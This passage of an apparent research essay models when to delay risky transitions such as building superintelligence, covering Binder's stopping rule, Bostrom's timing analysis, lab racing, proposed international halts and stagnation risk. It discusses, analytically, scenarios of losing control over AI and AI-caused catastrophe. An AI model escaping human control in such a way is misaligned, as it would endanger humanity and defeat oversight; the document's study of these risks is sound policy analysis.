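While a civilization defers a decision, its exposure to state risks adds up each year. It will also still face the risks of the transitions it has postponed, unless it decides never to make them. Postponing the settlement of other stars, for example, does not make the eventual launch more dangerous, but it leaves everyone exposed to the same wars and pandemics in the meantime. At the recomputed rate, the accumulated risk is 7.4 percent over a century and about 0.8 percent over Bostrom's delay of a decade. Whether a delay is worth this risk depends on how much it improves the choice or lowers the risk of the transition.

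Transitions can also change state risks. Bostrom expects that a well-made superintelligence would nearly eliminate natural risks and greatly reduce the danger of accidents with other technologies. Delaying superintelligence would therefore prolong exposure to these risks, but handling its development badly could cause an existential catastrophe. The distinction between state and transition risks does not settle which consideration matters more.

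It also leaves open how well people would use the extra time. Bostrom imagines a future weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of destroying civilization. Reaching that invention slowly would help, because nations might need generations of experience to learn to live without war, as the countries of the European Union did after centuries of fighting one another. He argues that controlling a superintelligence is different, because nobody can practise on the real thing and the work depends on theory and foresight. A century in which few people worked on the problem might prepare a civilization little better than ten years of serious research.

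## When further deliberation costs more than it gains

Even a civilization that uses its extra time well reaches a point where another year of preparation improves its prospects less than that year's risk reduces them. Damon Binder's 2021 model locates this point using only the hazard rate and the risk of acting. Bostrom (2026) calls the model minimalist in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

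### The stopping rule

Binder's main example is superintelligence, but the model fits any step that is dangerous to take and removes other dangers once it succeeds. A geoengineering project, for instance, might end the risk from climate change or cause a catastrophe of its own. Until someone takes the step, civilization faces the hazard rate h. If it acts at time T, the attempt ends in extinction with probability p(T) and otherwise leads to permanent safety. The risk p falls over time as people learn how to act safely. To succeed, civilization must survive until T and then get through the step, so its chance of success is

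W(T) = S(T)(1 − p(T))

Waiting slightly longer changes this chance at the rate

W′(T) = S(T)[−p′(T) − h(1 − p(T))]

The first term in the brackets is the risk that another year of learning removes. The second is the chance that a catastrophe during the year destroys a civilization that would have acted successfully. Waiting pays as long as the first is larger, or in other words as long as

−p′(T)/(1 − p(T)) > h

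The left side is the proportional gain in the chance of acting safely. A rise from 50 to 51 percent is a proportional gain of 2 percent, which would justify waiting a year if the annual hazard rate were below 2 percent.

Now suppose that p falls at a steady proportional rate r, so that −p′ = rp. Waiting stops paying when rp = h(1 − p), which gives

p* = h/(r + h)

If the risk of acting, p, falls by 10 percent a year and the hazard rate is 0.1 percent, civilization should act once p reaches about 1 percent. If the hazard rate is 1 percent, it should act at about 9 percent. Only the ratio of the hazard rate h to the rate of decline r matters, so slower learning raises the threshold just as a higher hazard rate does. If p fell by only 1 percent a year and the hazard rate were 0.1 percent, the threshold would also be about 9 percent.

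If acting today would carry a 50 percent risk, r is 10 percent and h is 0.1 percent, the best time to act is 39 years from now, which gives a 95 percent chance of success. Acting 20 years too early would lower that chance by about four percentage points, and acting 20 years too late would lower it by about one. Waiting somewhat too long therefore does little harm in this example, but waiting 1,000 years would cut the chance of success to 37 percent, which is worse than acting today.

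If the hazard rate never falls below some positive level, there is a limit to how long a civilization should wait, however dangerous the step is. Its chance of succeeding later cannot exceed its chance of surviving until then. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 4,600 years is about 1 percent, so even a civilization with only a 1 percent chance of success today would do better to act now than to wait longer than that.

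Progress need not follow this curve. McAleese guesses that the risk from building superintelligence starts at 50 percent and falls by about one percentage point a year. If state risks are 0.003 percent a year, as he estimates, it would be worth waiting the full 50 years until the problem is solved. But he thinks the risk from other new technologies is far higher and expects research to eventually bring diminishing returns, so he advises against a delay of hundreds or thousands of years. High enough estimates of the other dangers can favor haste. *Differential technological development*, an earlier post, applied a simple model to a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and found that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce the total exposure to extreme risks.

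The rule compares each moment only with the next, so it can miss later gains. Suppose the risk of acting will stay at 20 percent for ten years, until a new method cuts it to 5 percent, and the hazard rate is 0.5 percent a year. Each year before the breakthrough, the rule favours acting at once, which gives an 80 percent chance of success, but waiting the full ten years gives 90 percent. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’*, which adds pauses to an economic model of AI risk, had this problem. Its code for finding the best pause stopped at local optima, and a correction in August 2025 reported that some pauses were worthwhile.

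### From a safe decision to a good one

People who propose a long reflection want a better decision as well as a safer one. The same reasoning applies if we replace 1 − p(T) with V(T), the share of attainable value that a decision at time T would secure. Civilization then maximizes S(T)V(T), and should wait only while V′/V, the proportional yearly improvement in its decision, exceeds h. In *Supplement*, MacAskill (2026) similarly estimates the value of the future by multiplying the chance of surviving this century by the expected value of what follows if humanity survives.

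*With the future of the world in your hands* uses a bet whose winnings would grow if invested to show that the size of the stake does not affect how long to deliberate. A larger stake raises the value of further thought and the loss from delay equally, so the right length of time to think depends only on how fast the bettor learns and how fast the money would grow. It is therefore not enough to argue that the future is too important to decide in a hurry, or that it is too important to put at risk for another year, because the two arguments cancel out.

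Suppose that deciding now would secure 60 percent of attainable value and deciding after 1,000 years would secure all of it. Waiting is then better only if civilization has more than a 60 percent chance of lasting that long, which requires a hazard rate below about 0.05 percent a year. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of survival is 37 percent, and at 0.01 percent it is 90 percent. Ord's estimate without AI implies a rate of 0.077 percent, which is too high to justify this wait. The superforecasters' rate of 0.013 percent is low enough, but it covers only extinction.

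Comparing two dates leaves out the dates between them, and which of these is best depends on when the learning happens. The next table compares two patterns of learning, with percentages showing the expected share of attainable value. In the first, half of the remaining shortfall disappears every century, so most of the improvement comes early. In the second, the decision improves by a steady four percentage points per century.

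| Hazard rate | Deciding after 1,000 years | Best date with early learning | Best date with steady learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 37% | After about 170 years: 74% | Now: 60% |
| 0.05% a year | 61% | After about 260 years: 82% | After 500 years: 62% |
| 0.01% a year | 90% | After about 480 years: 94% | After 1,000 years: 90% |

If existential risk is 0.1 percent a year, reflecting for 1,000 years is much worse than deciding immediately, but if most of the learning comes early, reflecting for 170 years is much better than either. There can therefore be a good case for some reflection even when continuing it for millennia would be too dangerous. Speeding up deliberation would also change the best date for the decision.

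The starting figure of 60 percent may be too high. MacAskill illustrates his model with an 80 percent chance of survival and a future that then achieves only 10 percent of its potential. If deciding now secured 10 percent and deciding after 1,000 years secured everything, waiting would be better at any hazard rate below 0.23 percent, which is higher than the rate implied by Ord's estimate for all dangers together. Poor present judgement is therefore a strong reason to delay only if we expect later judgement to be good. If 1,000 years of thought raised the share from 10 percent to just 20, the threshold would fall to 0.07 percent.

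Multiplying S by V also treats survival and good judgement as independent, and they probably aren't. MacAskill imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 percent of the maximum, or badly run, with a 38 percent risk and a future worth 1 percent. Multiplying the averages gives an expected value of 8 percent, but calculating each case separately and then averaging gives 9.6 percent. He uses the example to argue that rescuing a badly run world achieves less than it seems to. Similarly, the civilizations most likely to perish during a long reflection may be the ones whose futures would have been worth little, in which case the average hazard rate overstates how much value is lost by waiting.

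### Whether deciding ends the danger

Binder's model assumes that success removes all other risk, and how much risk waiting adds depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that a hazard rate h₁ remains after success. Success then lowers the hazard rate by only h − h₁, so this difference replaces h in the rule. If the step removes half of a hazard of 0.1 percent, and p falls by 10 percent a year, civilization should wait until p is about 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent. If the step leaves the hazard unchanged, concern for survival gives no reason to hurry.

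This weakens the objection to some kinds of deferral much more than others. A constitution for dividing up the galaxies would do little to prevent an engineered pandemic on Earth, so a civilization that adopted one today would face the same dangers over the next 1,000 years as one still debating its terms. In the worked example, the 37 percent chance of survival would apply to both choices, and waiting would be the better choice at any hazard rate, as long as nearly all the value at stake lies beyond those 1,000 years. Settling other stars is different because distant settlements might survive a disaster on Earth.

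A step can also make the world more dangerous. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes scenarios in which AI transforms the economy without reducing existential risk, and the extinction hazard rises as consumption grows. In one version, the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises linearly when consumption grows exponentially. A civilization that expected this would have reason to delay the step for the sake of its survival, even if it could take the step itself safely.

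### Whether the choice stays open

Binder assumes that civilization can act whenever it likes, but *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk* suggests that people today may have the last chance to aim for the best achievable future before some other future gets locked in, most likely through advanced AI. If that chance had a 1 percent probability of disappearing each year, and the future locked in instead were worthless, the 1 percent would add to the hazard rate. With the other numbers in Binder's first example unchanged, the acceptable risk of acting would rise from 1 percent to about 10 percent. It would rise less if the locked-in future had some value.

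Choices can also disappear gradually. In an article excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, Hanson argues that people's many small choices tend to move together, and within a few decades add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. If he is right, a civilization could postpone every large decision for centuries and still have most of them settled by habit and custom. But changes that are hard to undo can still be reversed, and societies have abolished institutions as entrenched as slavery. Only changes that nobody could ever undo belong in the hazard rate, and Hanson's argument doesn't show how much of the change would be of that kind.

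### What changes during the wait

In Binder's model the hazard rate follows its own course, whatever the civilization does. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes the danger depend on how advanced AI already is when its developers pause. A short pause reduces the total risk if

mA > w

Here m is the proportion by which a month of safety research cuts all later risk, A is the cumulative risk still ahead, and w is the monthly risk of waiting with the existing systems.

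Gan tests this condition on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts within 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that figure and notes that other forecasters give much lower ones. With the usual amount of safety research, a month's pause at the start lowers the cumulative risk by 0.117, from a total of 1.386. From about month 16, a pause raises the risk, because the existing systems are already dangerous and little future risk remains for new knowledge to reduce. A civilization that plans a long pause therefore has good reason to begin it before building the dangerous technology.

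Delay may also do little harm now and much more later. *With the future of the world in your hands* considers an economy that grows at 8 percent a year today and accelerates towards explosive growth in 2047. The best plan in this model is to spend nearly all of the remaining calm period thinking. However, the post concedes that a company building transformative AI partly determines the growth rate, which the model takes as given. Similarly, a power that stockpiles weapons while it deliberates can't take the hazard rate as given, because the stockpiling affects it.

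Deliberation may not improve decisions steadily, and it may make them worse. The annual break-even rate of 0.05 percent in the worked example applies to the combined risk of losing the value at stake by any means. A 0.05 percent chance each year that a dogma or a ruling faction permanently took over the deliberation and ruined its result would reach that rate even with no risk of extinction. If V began to fall, every further year of deliberation would be a loss. In a world with almost no risk, whether to keep deliberating would depend on the other losses from delay, such as the loss of distant galaxies.

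Knowledge can lose its value too. In Gan's scenario, the best time for a year-long pause is normally the very beginning. If half the safety knowledge became useless as AI advanced, and stronger models made safety research up to three times as productive, the best time would move to the tenth month. Pausing then would leave a 27 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for pausing at the start. The gain is small because delaying the pause leaves the earlier months less protected. Moral deliberation may have a similar problem if the conclusions one generation reaches mean little to the next. Nobody has measured how quickly V rises or how much of the gain lasts, so the dates in the table above show only how much the answer depends on these numbers.

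### Why self-interested actors move too early

The rule so far assumes that whoever decides cares only about humanity's survival. Binder points out that most actors care more about the survival of themselves, their ideals or their descendants, which is less secure than humanity's. A government threatened by nuclear war might face a 1 percent annual risk of ruin while humanity as a whole faces 0.1 percent. If superintelligence would remove both dangers, and the risk of building it falls by 10 percent a year, the government would do best by its own values to go ahead when that risk reaches 9 percent, while humanity would do best to wait until it reaches 1 percent.

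If the risk starts at 50 percent, the government would act after 17 years instead of 39. This would raise its own chance of surviving from 67 to 77 percent but lower humanity's from 95 to 89 percent. The government judges the probabilities correctly and need not be reckless to act this early, because waiting is more dangerous for it than for humanity.

Individuals have even more to fear, since someone with about 40 years left to live faces an average risk of death of roughly 2.5 percent a year. If superintelligence could end ageing, that person should accept a 20 percent risk of extinction under the same formula. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which Houlden extended, supports this point with an economic model in which each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. If people value consumption on a logarithmic scale, the best plan is to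 continue for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than that, as economists often assume, the best plan is to stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. But if AI also makes people live longer, large risks may be worth taking even in the second case, because added years of life don't lose their value as added consumption does.

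Fear of defeat can have the same effect as fear of death. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control over AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Companies are also motivated by the desire to win. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each laboratory considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates. In the model, they get through the period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4 percent.

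Gan's model takes the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs, again from the AI Futures Project, so the result shows what would have to motivate laboratories if they raced this fast, not that they would. At racing speed, a further month of delay would cut the cumulative risk by 0.083, eleven times the reduction that laboratories would forgo through impatience and neglect of other laboratories' losses alone (less than 0.0075). In the model, the hope of beating rivals accounts for the rest of their reluctance to wait. In Binder's terms, the possible loss of the prize adds to the private cost of waiting, just as the fear of nuclear war does.

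### When sharing safety techniques backfires

Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique can raise existential risk because private and shared interests differ. This can happen if the technique makes a step safe enough for a selfish actor to take but not yet safe enough for humanity.

For example, suppose that a careful laboratory could launch superintelligence today at a risk of 5 percent but plans to wait until the risk is 1 percent. A selfish rival would face a risk of 50 percent today and will launch once its own risk falls to 9 percent. Both risks fall by 10 percent a year, and humanity's hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year. If the careful laboratory keeps its methods private, it launches first, after 16 years, and the total risk, including the risk from waiting, is 2.6 percent. If it publishes its methods now, the rival's risk drops to 5 percent and the rival launches at once,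 which nearly doubles the total risk.

The result reverses if the rival is not as far behind. A rival that faced a risk of 20 percent would reach its threshold after eight years, well before the careful laboratory was ready, and the total risk would be almost 10 percent. Publishing the methods would halve the total risk, because the rival would launch at 5 percent instead. In this example, sharing does harm only when it lets a selfish actor overtake a careful one.

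Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a related model, by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which companies choose how powerful a system to build, not when to build it. A shared breakthrough in safety lets them build more powerful and riskier systems to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit. It can also increase risk overall, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice. The model doesn't rule out Binder's case, because its companies don't choose their timing, but it suggests that competition will more often cancel the benefit of a safety technique than cause the technique to increase risk. If companies are already building the most powerful systems they can, they can't respond this way, so any safety improvement reduces risk. The benefit of small improvements is most likely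 to be lost when companies were holding back out of caution.

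## The case of postponing superintelligence

Whether to build superintelligence is the one decision of this kind that governments could postpone today, and some politicians want them to. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would pause advanced AI development, outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

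Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes the most detailed case against a long delay. In his calculation, unlike Binder's, the harm from waiting is mostly ordinary death among people now alive, and existential risk is a small part of it.

### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, whereas some other writers compare it to Russian roulette. The patient might die during surgery, but without it the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack adds up, and the patient dies within months. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day while superintelligence is postponed, and a well-made one might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

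The analogy uses a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal perspective would also count everyone who might live later and make existential risk the central concern. Bostrom leaves that analysis for future work.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average without it. Superintelligence might hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise their remaining life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, their life expectancy is 1,400 × (1 − x) years, which exceeds 40 years as long as x is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, that threshold would fall to 33 percent.

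### How long the model would wait

The next model allows for delay. Everyone faces a yearly death rate m₀ of 2.5 percent before the launch and m₁ of 0.07 percent after a successful one, while safety research lowers the risk of the launch at a proportional rate r. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place once that risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

This is close to Binder's rule, with the rate of ordinary death in place of the hazard rate. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is eight months when the risk starts at 20 percent and nine years when it starts at 50 percent. Most of the waits Bostrom calculates are shorter than ten years. Very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary, and very slow progress makes it nearly useless, so a launch risk of 50 percent that fell by only 1 percent a year would justify no wait.

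The model's constant death rate overstates the harm of a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year, less than a third of the rate in the model. The rate for people now alive will rise as they age, so the model is more accurate for a delay of decades than for one of a few years.

Discounting, or giving less weight to later years of life, makes the distant reward less attractive. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the eight-month wait grows to 2.6 years, and the case with 50 percent risk changes from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, an immediate launch is best in both cases, because impatient people don't want to wait for the better life. But when the risk falls by 10 percent a year, even an infinitely better life would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above 34 percent.

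Bostrom suggests reaching the capability for superintelligence quickly and then pausing before deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after a finished system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. He expects progress to stay fairly fast for about a year, then slow because the easy problems have been solved. In most of his scenarios, the best pause before deployment lasts months or a few years.

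Bostrom also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The best policy is then to launch early after repeated passes and hold back after failures. However, the advice to hurry depends on the burst of rapid learning, which is an assumption. It also depends on the first developer having enough of a lead to stop, and Bostrom puts any developer's current lead at a few months at most.

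### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of taking a position he can disown. Häggström argues that readers will take Bostrom's paper as advice to hurry, while Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. In the discussion under his post, Bostrom defended the method as standard philosophy and noted that several of his earlier papers did the same for the impersonal view. This is a fair defence of the method, but as one commenter observed, the paper presents surgery as the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only on a person-affecting view.

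A deeper objection is that people now alive care about more than their own years of life. Häggström expects that most people would refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with even a 1 percent chance that AI kills them in 2030. When a critic made a similar point, Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on future generations than on amenities for current voters. The critic answered that the model requires people not to mind if there are no future generations, which is very different from caring less about them.

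Even slight concern for the future greatly changes the result. Another commenter re-ran the model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for later generations. In the case where the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch fell from 19 percent to about 6 percent, and those who wait could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

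The same commenter noted that the model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people. Most people would find it monstrous to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, yet that would at least leave survivors who could rebuild. Bostrom replied that the 97 percent threshold shows only when life expectancy rises, and does not mean that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected outcomes match. This is a reason to reject the lottery, but the model still omits the added harm of extinction.

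Häggström also objects that the paper ignores consent. He thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a total ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone develops superintelligence. Bostrom models the possibility that medicine could extend life without superintelligence, though others complained that he gives it no probability. In his model, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, they would lose less by waiting 50 years than they now lose by waiting ten. In the discussion, Bostrom went further and accepted that if people were safe individually and collectively, even the person-affecting view would favour much slower development.

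### If only humanity's survival counts

Binder's rule can give a rough version of the analysis that Bostrom left undone. The table uses a hazard rate of 0.077 percent a year, which Ord's estimates imply for all dangers except AI, and compares the resulting waits with those from Bostrom's basic formula.

| Risk of launching now | Yearly fall in that risk | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for humanity's survival |
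|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months, then launch at 19% risk | 31 years, then launch at 0.7% |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years, at 19% | 40 years, at 0.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 4 years, at 3% | 9 years, at 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% | None, at 50% | 190 years, at 7% |
| 95% | 1% | 31 years, at 69% | 260 years, at 7% |

In the first row, waiting 31 years instead of eight months raises humanity's chance of survival from 81 to 97 percent. It also cuts the life expectancy of people now alive from about 1,120 years to 650, because more than half of them die before the launch. Someone who cares about both would choose a date in between.

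The longest waits are the least reliable estimates, because Binder's assumptions would have to hold for centuries. The gap between the columns is more reliable, because the ordinary death rate is about 30 times the assumed hazard rate for humanity.

### The proposal for a long halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California want the whole world to stop developing superintelligence. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Developers train an AI by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers rather than writing its goals by hand, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will pursue in a new situation. If developers make a mistake with a superintelligence, there might be nobody left to correct it.

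*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sample treaty on the book's website, defines artificial superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Anyone who breaks the treaty's limits on development without authorization is presumed to be trying to build it. A new international agency would enforce the limits, and its director could tighten them immediately in an emergency, subject to a vote within 30 days. The treaty has no end date, although Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically enhanced researchers.

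The institute's governance team worked out a similar plan in more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and supervise runs above 10²². Several models had already passed the higher limit by 2025. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms and require every group of more than 16 high-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility. People could go on using existing models.

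The halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a field of safety research with years of proven success, agreement among experts that its methods work on superintelligence, and a single, globally monitored development project. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Unlike the book's argument, theirs does not depend on near-certain doom, because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. That figure alone does not determine how long a halt should last, but on the impersonal view it would justify a long one if research kept making progress. When they republished the plan in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues still saw no political will to carry it out.

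### The yearly risk during a halt

Ord's non-AI figure is only a starting point for the hazard rate during a halt. The full rate has three parts:

h(t) = n(t) + u(t) + b(t)q(t)

Here n is the yearly risk from dangers unrelated to AI, u is the risk from the use of existing AI systems, b is the yearly chance that someone builds superintelligence despite the halt, and q is the chance that this ends in catastrophe.

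Nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters would continue to threaten humanity. At 0.077 percent a year, this background risk adds up to 2.3 percent over 30 years. Bostrom expects it to grow as other powerful technologies appear.

The risk from existing models would probably rise at first, because people could keep copying them and finding new uses for them after development stopped. Recent cyberattacks suggest how this happens. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked increase in such attacks from September 2026, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency found the attacks faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, and judged that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.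 The attacks are far from an existential threat, but they are evidence of how quickly a dangerous ability spreads.

A halt would give defenders time to catch up with attackers whose models had stopped improving. Scher and colleagues think it may eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems, though attackers could have the advantage for a while. Defence against some biological weapons, however, could remain too difficult or expensive. The risk from existing models could therefore peak and then decline in cybersecurity while persisting in biology.

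How high the risk peaks depends on when the halt begins. If developers have already trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, or one that can do most AI research by itself, limits on training are no longer enough. Inspectors would also have to control how people use existing models, which is far more intrusive. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited experts whose median dates for automated AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. The AI Futures Project, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If so, a treaty that took several years to negotiate would start from a much more dangerous position than its designers had in mind.

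A halt would most reduce b, the chance that someone builds superintelligence in a given year. Without a halt, it might be close to certain that someone would build it within a few years. With one, the remaining danger would come from secret projects and countries outside the agreement. If a secret attempt had a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, even a 0.15 percent chance of an attempt each year would make the total risk twice that from non-AI dangers alone. At 1 percent a year, the chance of an attempt within 30 years would be 26 percent, and the chance of a resulting catastrophe 13 percent. That is still much lower than the 50 percent risk of launching today, so a halt can be worth having even if it doesn't prevent every attempt.

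The pause proposed by Scher and colleagues would tend to become harder to enforce as algorithms improve. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest group the plan would leave unmonitored, would need two years at full speed to reach its limit of 10²⁴ operations. A training run 100 times larger would take them 200 years. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year. After five years at that pace, the same 16 chips could match the larger run in ten months. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered roughly two years' worth of improvement at once. This is why the plan restricts research as well as chips, even though its designers dislike doing so.

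### Pent-up computing power

Bostrom warns that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a halt, AI could advance explosively once the halt ends, and more dangerously than if progress had been steady. People would also have had no practice living with the intermediate systems. A commenter replied that a proper halt would stop work on both hardware and algorithms. The plan from Scher and colleagues restricts only algorithm research and lets factories keep making AI chips as long as the coalition can track them, so computing power would continue to accumulate. They concede that a country could then break the agreement quickly, whereas dismantling the chips and their supply chain might put any such attempt a decade or more away.

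Whether this makes a halt self-defeating depends on how much safety research achieves in the meantime. Suppose that launching today carries a 50 percent risk, and that pent-up computing power would double whatever risk remains after a 20-year halt. If research cut the remaining risk by 5 percent a year, the risk would fall to 18 percent, then double to 36 percent. If research cut it by only 1 percent a year, the final risk would be 82 percent, much higher than the risk of launching today.

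Bostrom and the supporters of a halt disagree about how fast safety research would advance during one. He expects the most useful work to begin when researchers have the finished system to study, which a halt rules out. Scher and colleagues answer that the first such systems may be neither trustworthy nor controllable, and that nobody can predict when in training a model becomes dangerous. Under their plan for a single monitored project, the coalition could at least release the accumulated computing power gradually and study each stronger system before building the next.

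## Stopping technological progress at a dangerous level

A ban on superintelligence would stop one line of research, while some versions of the long reflection, such as Dai's, would stop nearly all research. During such a halt nobody would invent new weapons, but nuclear arsenals and the knowledge of how to alter a virus would still exist, and nobody would invent better defences against them. Stagnation, a long period in which technology advances little or not at all, could therefore preserve the dangers that existed when it began.

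Trammell and Aschenbrenner developed this argument most fully in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Their December 2024 version concludes that faster progress usually lowers total risk or leaves it unchanged. In the December 2025 version, they instead look for the pace of progress that minimizes risk, and find that it is "typically positive" and may be high. A civilization progressing more slowly than that could become both richer and safer by speeding up.

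### Passing through danger faster

In the simplest model of the 2024 version, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Each level combines dangers, such as the ability to engineer pathogens, with protections, such as vaccines and early detection. Let h(A) be the hazard rate at level A, and v(A) the speed at which technology passes through that level. A small advance dA then takes dA/v(A) years, so there are two ways to write cumulative risk:

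∫ h(A(t)) dt = ∫ h(A)/v(A) dA

The left side adds up the risk by year, and the right side adds it up by level. Speed appears only in the denominator on the right, so faster progress reduces the risk at every level. If a civilization takes 50 years to pass through a range of technology with a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year, the cumulative risk is 0.1. Passing through in 25 years would halve it.

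People living through the acceleration might not notice the benefit. If the next levels of technology are more dangerous than today's, faster progress brings them sooner and makes the yearly risk climb more steeply. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that this could create an "illusion of risky growth".

The safety of stopping is an illusion only if further progress would eventually end the danger. When the total risk over all levels of technology is infinite, catastrophe is certain whether progress is fast or slow, and a temporary acceleration can make it happen sooner. The rising-hazard scenarios in *The Economics of p(doom)* are of this kind. In such scenarios, a civilization would probably last longer if it stopped early, at a low level of danger, though it would not last forever.

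### What permanent stagnation implies

If technological progress stops for good, the hazard rate in this model stays at whatever positive level it had reached, and the chance of survival shrinks towards zero over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that returning to an earlier level of technology would not help. The hazard rate in 1924 may have been much lower than today's, but a world reset to 1924 would face the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological hazards again. If the century were repeated enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

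The result follows from its assumptions, but it applies only to a stop that never ends. If the rate of existential risk is low enough, a civilization can still have good odds of completing a fixed period of reflection, so the technological level at which it stops matters a great deal.

The hazard rate could also change while technology stays the same. Governments could dismantle weapons, negotiate treaties and install existing protective equipment. If such measures kept reducing the yearly risk fast enough, a civilization could survive without any new inventions. However, dangerous techniques could also keep spreading, which would raise the risk.

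### Growing rich enough to pay for safety

The simple model gives no reason to expect that later technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce risk. The planner uses a share x of the consumption that technology makes possible, so actual consumption is C = Ax. With the values in their main example, the hazard rate is

h = 0.00012 × A × x²

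If x stays the same, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate. But if a society kept its consumption constant as technology doubled, x would halve, the x² term would fall to a quarter of its value, and the hazard rate would fall by half. In this model, new technology makes the world more dangerous but also creates more than enough wealth to offset the danger, if people choose to spend it that way.

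Whether a society gives up consumption for safety as it grows richer depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. A poor society gains a lot from extra consumption, so it adopts risky technologies as they arrive. In a rich society, another percentage point of consumption adds little to well-being, while a catastrophe would destroy a more valuable future. The planner in the model therefore gives up a growing share of potential consumption, and the hazard rate first rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this path an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with the way pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

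The hazard rate falls fast enough to make long-term survival possible only if doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra unit by more than half. In the example, doubling consumption cuts that value by about 65 percent, in line with common estimates in economics. If it cuts the value by exactly half, the hazard rate eventually declines like 1/t, which is too slow.

The example starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and technology grows by 2 percent a year. The hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines. From today, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. A sudden leap of ten years in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because civilization would skip ten years of risk with a cumulative hazard of 0.011.

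The same calculation shows how much stopping lowers the chance of long-term survival. The table gives that chance if technology stands still for a fixed time and then continues along its original path.

| Length of the stop | Starting today, at 0.1% a year | Starting at the peak, at 0.18% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 64% | 64% |
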